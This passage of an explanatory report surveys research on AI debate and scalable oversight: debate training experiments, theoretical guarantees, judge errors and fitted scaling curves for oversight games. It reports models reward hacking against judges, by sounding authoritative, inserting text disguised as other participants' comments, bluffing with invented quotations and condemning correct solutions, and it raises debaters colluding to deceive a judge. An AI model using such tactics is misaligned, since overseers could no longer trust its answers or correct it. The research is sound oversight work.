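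Evaluators did approve more wrong answers from these trained models, and the criticism does not change that. But it weakens the inference that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, and the size of the increases is little evidence of what would happen if the reward model could check the answer. The rerun had no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would catch more or fewer of the wrong answers from the model that reached 72%. It also did not retrain the programming model, where the problem was milder because the code cut off only roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

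Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach models to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. These results cover the model's language and ratings, but not the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught.

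### Training debaters to win

Training a model against its evaluator might improve the evaluator's accuracy if the model also has to argue against an opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on QuALITY questions about stories the judge could not see. Anthropic (2023) had already tried self-play with a judge trained on questions with known answers, but according to Arnesen and colleagues, this did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy.

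The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had trained further on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this step, the judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* raised this objection to Khan and colleagues' earlier consultancy results, in which the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

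The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. They first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Then they debated copies of themselves. For each position in a debate, the team drew different speeches for the same side and recorded how much confidence the judge ended up placing in that side. Training made the speech that led to higher confidence more likely. The method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs. If the two speeches earned rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

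1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *γ* sets how much a difference in reward counts. With *γ* at 10, speeches that left the judge 70% and 50% confident would give a target of 88%, while speeches at 52% and 50% would give 55%. The model therefore learned most from speeches that clearly changed the judge's mind. No step of the debaters' self-play training used the right answers.

Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the models were trained to debate (p < 10⁻⁶). Their accuracy rose with the debaters' win rate, as it had when Khan and colleagues selected among drafts.

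Training consultants in the same way produced no such trend. With a single consultant, this is partly because of the ceiling on judge accuracy described earlier. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added a stronger baseline without that ceiling, double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer. It differs from debate only in that neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

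Double consultancy closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and less of it from rebuttals, as in the experiments on prompted models. But even with double consultancy, the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Debaters seem to have learned to give better evidence by training against an opponent, and consultants, who trained without one, seem not to have learned this.

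The gain is small and was measured under favorable conditions. The judge was a more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was having read the story. It could also rely on verified quotations. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment measures only the judge's accuracy, not whether training on the judge's verdicts would improve a model's own answers.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

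More recent studies let the model choose its own answer. One copy of the model, the solver, works on a problem. Another copy, the critic, comments on the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Training rewards the solver when the judge accepts the solution and the critic when the judge rejects it. The main question is whether the solver's answers improve, since developers would normally release the solver without the critic or the judge.

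Wells and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026 on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition math questions. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four kinds of training: consultancy, a single critique, a longer debate in which the solver replied and the critic had the last word, and training on the known answers.

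The solver's accuracy rose with all four training methods. With the weak judge, both forms of debate did better than consultancy and worse than training on the known answers, as the team had predicted. The four methods gave similar results when the judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The judge's accuracy, by contrast, fell. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, it dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final speech, when the solver could no longer answer. The same tactics misled the stronger judge more slowly.

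The solver could keep improving while its judge got worse because training depends on whether right answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones, which is not the same as the judge's accuracy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers approved | 90% | 10% |
| Judge's accuracy | 74% | 42% |
| Extra reward for being right | None | 20 points |

Judge A is much more accurate, but only because it approves nearly everything and most answers are right. It gives the solver no incentive to be correct. Judge B rejects most right answers, but it is still three times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A solver can therefore learn from a badly biased judge, provided the bias affects right and wrong answers alike. Such a judge would still be unreliable for checking whether a particular answer is right.

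These early results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. The team attributed the critic's behavior to the rules, which gave the critic no reason to be honest and let it speak last. They suggested penalties for baseless criticism and simultaneous closing statements.

### Debate training that kept the judge's verdicts useful

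A Google DeepMind team reported a better outcome in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The team's leaders included Zachary Kenton, the first author of the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model takes the place of the human evaluator.

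One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both solver and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the solver could at first, but the solver soon overtook it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six of them were favorable, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

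They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Like macro-F1, the MCC does not give a judge a high score for approving everything. In the invented example near the start of the report, where the evaluator's accuracy rose from 82% to 89.5%, its MCC would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.38.

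Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to sound authoritative, call problems flawed and insert text disguised as another participant's comments. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

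With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the known answers, or about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On a task without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

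Some of that stability may come from the training settings. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, so the difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests.

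### Limits on the critic

The result also depended on keeping the critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, they kept getting longer, and the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a word limit leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

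Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. In one version, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming them earned less reward. Some of its criticisms were sound, such as pointing out skipped steps, but others were quibbles about the wording of the question.

Training against an evaluator could also push a model toward correct answers. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model prompted to give wrong answers is easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

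In another experiment, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and reward hacking began sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply helped more, although a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. With the reply, the weakened judge could train a solver nearly as well as the normal judge could with only a critic. This is some of the best evidence that longer debates can make up for a weaker judge. But the speeches were not good. Facing only the weak judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs and invented quotations, and when the solver could reply, it became more aggressive too.

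The researchers also trained a critic using the known answers, to see how good it could get. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. When its reward instead depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So the critic could recognize correct solutions but had trouble convincing a weaker judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

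### Whether the critic has to be trained

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment examined which parts of debate training make it effective. Training runs are expensive, so the group imitated them by selecting from many sampled outputs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then judged every combination.

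The group could vary how strongly it selected for winning solutions and, separately, for critiques that led the judge to reject them. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N*, the chance that it is the best of *n* random draws is

(*k* / *N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% under random selection. A solution in the middle has a chance of about 0.03%.

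Selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, even though the solutions won the judge's approval more often. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same method raised the solver's accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic generally raised accuracy and stopped the decline on programming problems. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

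Selecting critiques for their success against the solver brought no significant gain over using a critic that simply followed its prompt. This challenges the idea that debate is a contest in which each side must improve to keep up with the other.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that solver and critic must train together, after preliminary runs in which critics that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Selection can only choose among outputs a model already sometimes produces, while long training can teach the solver new ways to mislead that a fixed critic may be unable to counter. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might help only once the solver has learned to get past an ordinary one.

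Neither side of the comparison has strong evidence. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions in its main analysis, and the uncertainty grew as it selected more strongly, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its critics could not reason privately, and often raised false objections before finding a real one. Kenton and colleagues mention their fixed critics only briefly and give no figures.

### Why the outcomes differ

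The table sets the training experiments side by side. It leaves out Arcadia Alignment, which trained nothing and measured only the solver's accuracy.

| Experiment | Evaluator used in training | Model's accuracy | Evaluator's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on stories and programs (Wen and colleagues) | Reward model without the story, or two easy tests | Barely changed | People's accuracy fell |
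| Consultancy on stories (Arnesen and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Not measured | No upward trend |
| Debate on stories (Arnesen and colleagues) | The same | Not measured | Accuracy rose 4 points |
| Longer debate on mathematics (Wells and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Rose | Accuracy fell sharply |
| No critic, harder mathematics (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Rose, then fell | MCC fell steadily |
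| Critic with a word limit, harder mathematics (Kenton and colleagues) | The same | Rose and held | MCC stable for much longer |

The evaluator's access to the truth seems to matter most. The reward models in the first row could not check an answer about a story they had never seen, so the model could raise its score only by being more convincing. The judge in the last row could solve two thirds of the problems itself. Two studies varied only the judge, and in both a weaker judge failed sooner. A judge that stays the same while the model improves becomes weaker by comparison, so this result is directly relevant to a growing capability gap.

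Wells and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both rewarded critics only for rejection, and both found that unrestrained critics exploited the judge. In one study, a word limit prevented this. In the other, the critic spoke last in a longer exchange, and the judge was much less capable.

Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation. The Qwen solver could already do most of the MATH problems, but Wells and colleagues made it artificially weak by limiting each speech to 768 tokens. Its accuracy might then have improved largely because it recovered skills it already had. With little left to learn about mathematics, the solver would find it easier to increase its reward through persuasion. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differ in their models, judges, rules and training methods.

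Results also depend on how long training lasts, and the experiments are hard to compare on this. A four-point improvement after a few rounds of self-play doesn't show what would happen after many more. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic also improved at first, so a short experiment would have looked like a success. Reward hacking began sooner when the set of training problems was smaller. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill has to be learned for each kind of problem.

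All the trained debaters faced model judges, and all the tasks had answer keys. Of the training studies here, only the one by Wen and colleagues measured people's verdicts, and it gave those people no critic. Nobody has yet trained a debater for a long time and then tested whether people judge its arguments more accurately.

### Use by AI developers

Debate training is still a research method, as far as the public record shows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. They mention this in passing and do not describe a search. Laboratories also publish little about how they train their models, so undocumented use is possible.

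OpenAI ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, but that does not establish that the company trained a released model on verdicts reached with CriticGPT's help. Arcadia Alignment expects laboratories to turn to protocols like debate as tasks become too hard to supervise directly. Longer and more difficult training may slow this shift. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy with a critic than without one, and found multi-player training harder to run.

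## What theory and fitted curves say about larger capability gaps

Experiments can only use existing models, but evaluators may later have to judge far more capable ones. Some researchers have tried to address this by proving what a weak judge could achieve with ideal debaters, or with debaters that meet certain conditions. Others have measured how evaluators fare against a range of current models, fitted curves to the results and extended those curves to larger capability gaps.

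### How one disputed step can settle a large question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The complete case for an answer includes every argument, objection and reply, so it may be enormous, but a debate follows only one path through it. When a debater makes a false claim, the opponent disputes it, and the debater has to support it with further claims. If these imply the first claim, at least one of them must also be false, and the opponent disputes that one. Eventually the two disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check.

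One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 2^20 (about a million) whole numbers are prime. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice therefore also has to state how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge tests.

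The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests, and doubling the range would add only one more split. If Alice's total is right, Bob cannot win. But the method works only if Bob knows which half is wrong and the judge gets the final test right. Later research has found problems with both conditions.

### The theorem and its assumption of perfect play

Irving and colleagues stated the idea in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Their judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With a single model that proposes an answer *x* to a question *q*, the judge can settle problems of the form

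∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

or "there is an *x* that passes the judge's check". These problems make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the first debater wins only when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or "there is an *x* that passes the check whatever *y* the opponent chooses". Each further turn adds another symbol. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

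The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge carries out its check without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The proof shows that a judge's weakness does not by itself limit which questions debate can settle. But it covers only optimal debaters, so it does not imply that a judge becomes steadily more accurate as debaters get stronger.

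The debaters came close to optimal play in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, searching through 10,000 possible continuations before each move. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and the researchers let it try all nine. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

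When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Strong play helped a weak judge in this game, but the rules made lying difficult because debaters could not fake a pixel, just as debaters in later experiments could not fake a verified quotation.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using questions on physics and other topics. They found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant by a vague statement, they proposed saving a copy of the debater who made it. The opponent could question the copy later, and its answers could expose a contradiction because it would not know how the debate had gone since. But they found no solution to what they called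 obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The judge has time to check 20 steps, which gives a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

If the honest debater presents a correct argument of the same length, the dishonest one can make the same reply. In both cases the judge sees a long argument whose steps almost always hold up, with one debater defending it and the other claiming it has a flaw somewhere. Splitting the argument in half, as in the example with primes, does not help if the honest debater cannot tell which half contains the flaw.

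Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A standard test can show that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if an honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. But they believe the two kinds of argument are harder to tell apart in realistic cases.

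A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where it fails, by repeatedly relying on claims that sound right but may not be. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build one for every physics question they were studying. Correct arguments did not look much simpler. In two examples, less than half of the argument contained around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. In debates without a fixed structure, it was less clear how much this tactic helped, because dishonest debaters already had many others.

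The problem undermines the assumption of optimal play. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough of it to verify. In complexity terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a class of problems with proofs that an efficient judge can check using randomness.

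Greater capability does not clearly solve this. A stronger debater can search longer arguments for flaws, but it may also reach conclusions through intuitions learned from huge numbers of examples. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts are often justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check. If models improve faster at answering such questions than at justifying their answers, debate will be able to check a smaller share of their work.

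### Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) replaced the unlimited debaters with debaters that run in polynomial time, and the judge does far less work than either. The task is a computation that sometimes needs a human judgment, such as whether a summary is fair. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the judge can verify any polynomial-time computation of this kind with a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

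This kind of debate requires the debaters to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The opponent can then examine the complete argument, so a dishonest debater cannot hide a flaw in parts that nobody has spelled out. But this loses the main advantage of the original proposal, which was that debaters only had to spell out the part in dispute.

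Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to get that advantage back. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

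The prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, whereas the critic in the original protocol had to find the flaw itself. The estimator can give low probabilities to many steps of the 1,000-step argument. If the prover cannot locate the flaw either, it cannot reliably identify a wrong probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always produce probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than the prover does.

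This gives two guarantees. An honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly affect whether the main claim is true. An honest estimator also wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one with an obfuscated argument.

An argument that needs 100 independent claims to all be true has about a 90% chance of holding if each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, but only about a 37% chance if each has a 99% chance. A difference of less than one percentage point in each estimate can therefore change whether the argument is likely to hold, and people can rarely judge probabilities that precisely. Because the protocol cannot distinguish correct arguments of this kind from false ones, it rejects both, which protects the catch rate but loses some correct answers.

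Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The July 2026 version reports that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version uses the overall (marginal) probability of each claim.

An argument is more likely to be stable if several separate pieces of evidence support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of code with many tests, where no single test is decisive but together they make it likely that the program works. However, if the tests share a mistaken assumption, they can all pass on a faulty program. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this problem while accepting that the theorem is correct under its assumptions. Its most concrete remedy relies on past records, but the post acknowledges that a patient adversary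 could build up a good record before attacking.

The estimator's guarantee also holds only on average, so some false claims will still get through. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, restricts its plan to settings where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Developers could then correct the model by continuing to train it during use. The proofs are less reassuring where a single wrong approval could be disastrous.

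### Judges who make predictable mistakes

All these protocols end with a human judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the proofs of doubly-efficient debate treat that judgment as correct by definition. But real judges make mistakes, and predictable mistakes do more damage than random ones.

Suppose a debate could end on any of 10,000 simple questions, and the judge would get 100 of them wrong. If the debate ended on a random question, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knows which 100 questions the judge gets wrong can try to steer the debate towards one of them. A more capable debater should be better at finding these questions, so the judge's average accuracy on simple questions doesn't predict how often the debater can exploit the judge's errors.

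In theoretical work from 2026, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce this risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Three judges who each make independent errors 10% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), though a vote cannot correct a misconception they share. Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial to test juries on the claims a hostile debater could steer them towards, not just on average cases.

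Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Their theorem implies that if judges are good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they did not know whether people are good enough. They suggested using group votes, giving more weight to better judges, training people to judge, and using debate only for kinds of questions that people judge well. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for partial remedies in the structure of the debate, including how counterarguments are used, when people give their judgments, and how they are trained.

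*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes human error in its mathematics. It considers one model and one person, who accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. Suppose each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, even allowing for the person's mistakes, and the person carries out a check on a true claim correctly 98% of the time.

| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
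|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 50% | 98% |
| 5 | At most 3.1% | 90% |
| 10 | At most 0.1% | 82% |

More checks catch more false claims but also give the person more chances to reject a true one. The limit on false acceptances holds whatever strategy the model uses and however much computing power it has, so it does not weaken as the capability gap grows. However, it requires checks for each task that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. A random test of whether a matrix product is correct is one such check, but it is much harder to see what check would work for a legal opinion or a research plan.

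Experiments also suggest that judging a single step is harder than the theory assumes. When the best judge in Kenton and colleagues' logic debates got the answer wrong, the honest debater had often named the flaw, but the judge had failed to use it. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also cites a 2020 experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. Their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

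### Separate ratings for overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against one another in four games in which one side tries to oversee and the other tries to defeat the oversight. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer, and the debaters are the models it oversees. Each model receives two Elo ratings in each game, one for each role. The ratings work as in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, so an overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400)). An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game therefore wins with probability 1/11, or about 9%.

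Engels and colleagues then related these game ratings to general capability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena. They expected three phases. Below some level of general capability, *g*₁, a model cannot play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as any competent adult does at tic-tac-toe. Between the two, its game rating rises in a straight line:

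- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* ≤ *g*₁
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* ≥ *g*₂

The slope *α* is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general capability. The researchers found all three phases in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether to include the flat sections or fit only a straight line.

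### Why a 400-point gap in general capability gives other figures

The 9% figure applies to a gap in the game's own ratings. A 400-point gap in general capability can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in the game, depending on the slope and on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable.

In an invented game, the overseer is 100 game points ahead when the two models have the same general capability, and the overseen model gains half a game point for each general point. If the overseen model becomes 400 general points stronger, it gains 200 game points and ends up 100 ahead. The overseer then wins about 36% of the time, rather than the 9% it would win if it were 400 game points behind. If the overseen model's game score did not rise with its general capability, the extra 400 general points would not change the overseer's chance of winning.

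Engels and colleagues also consider oversight in several steps, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The table applies their formula to another invented game, in which both sides gain one game point per point of general capability and the overseer leads by 400 game points when their general capabilities are equal. The total gap in general capability is again 400 points.

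| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Dividing the capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but more steps have to succeed. In this game, two steps work best. In a game that does not favor the overseer at equal capability, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success, from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

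Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a 400-point gap in general capability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates fall further as the overseen model becomes stronger.

At a 400-point gap, the estimate for debate is less than two points above chance, so a judge would learn almost nothing from a debate. At larger gaps, the estimate settles at about 50%. Debate still looks much safer than the other games, but this is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

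### Flat ratings for debaters and rising accuracy elsewhere

The ratings behind that estimate seem more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with their general capability, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on QuALITY and on the logic problems of PrOntoQA, and they consider this combination promising for oversight. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat.

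In this game, the debaters' side scores when the judge picks the wrong answer. Stronger debaters' ratings would have risen if they had misled judges more often and fallen if they had made judges more accurate. Flat ratings suggest that greater strength did no harm over the range tested, but they are not evidence that it helped.

The judges' improvement does not show that debate helped either, because TruthfulQA has no hidden text and a more capable judge may know more of the answers. A model judge can also be replaced by a better one, but people's ratings will not rise along the same line. With people as judges and flat debater ratings, the fitted lines predict that accuracy will not change as debaters improve.

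Other studies did find that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. Accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, and after the self-play training by Arnesen and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues found a modest overall trend in the same direction, mostly on tasks where the judge could not see the source text. Engels and colleagues, who took their debate prompts from Kenton and colleagues, assigned the debaters opposite answers to defend over three rounds and hid the source text from the judge on QuALITY and BoolQ.

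Several differences could explain why the trend disappeared. Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how well they persuaded judges in debates, while Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which replies users prefer in ordinary conversations, so a model can move up the Arena ranking without becoming a better debater. Khan and colleagues also verified quotations, which helped the debater defending the right answer. Engels and colleagues could easily have missed a modest trend because they used only 20 questions from each dataset, so one question changes accuracy by five points for any one pairing of judge and debaters.

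The rating model may also be too simple. It gives each judge and each set of debaters a single number and uses only the difference between them, so it cannot represent cases where stronger debaters help a capable judge but confuse a weak one. Elasky and colleagues found signs of such dependence, since debate helped when the critic had a clear lead over the judge and the judge could check its claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tentatively suggests that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. If so, a straight line fitted to small gaps could slope the wrong way for large ones.

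### How far the tested models lie below the frontier

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025. Their strongest model, a version of GPT-4o, had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1377, and their weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, had a rating of 1103. The widest gap between their models was therefore 274 points, so the success rates for a 400-point gap rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that no model reaches the upper plateau, although their theory predicts that models eventually will.

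The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, shows how much models have improved since the main debate experiments.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Points below GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | – |

Khan and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the best evidence that accuracy rises with debater skill comes from models roughly 39 index points below the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the stronger models that Elasky and colleagues used, but the gap between it and GPT-6 Astra is still about two fifths of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Opus 4.6. Index points cannot be converted into Chatbot Arena ratings, and the index does not measure how well a model argues or deceives. It shows only that general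 capability is now well beyond the range in which researchers observed the trends.

The newer results are mixed. On tasks without a hidden text, some of the stronger pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested in 2026 gained far more from debate than the judges tested in 2024 had. The different format may explain the improvement, but the result is still a reason not to assume that evaluators must get less help as models improve.

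Extrapolation is risky mainly because more capable models may behave differently, not just perform better. Engels and colleagues prompted their models to be deceptive, and acknowledge that training a model to act against its overseer would be a more realistic test. They also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, and warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The judge would then lose the opposition that all of these protocols depend on, and a curve fitted to debaters that do oppose each other would not predict this.
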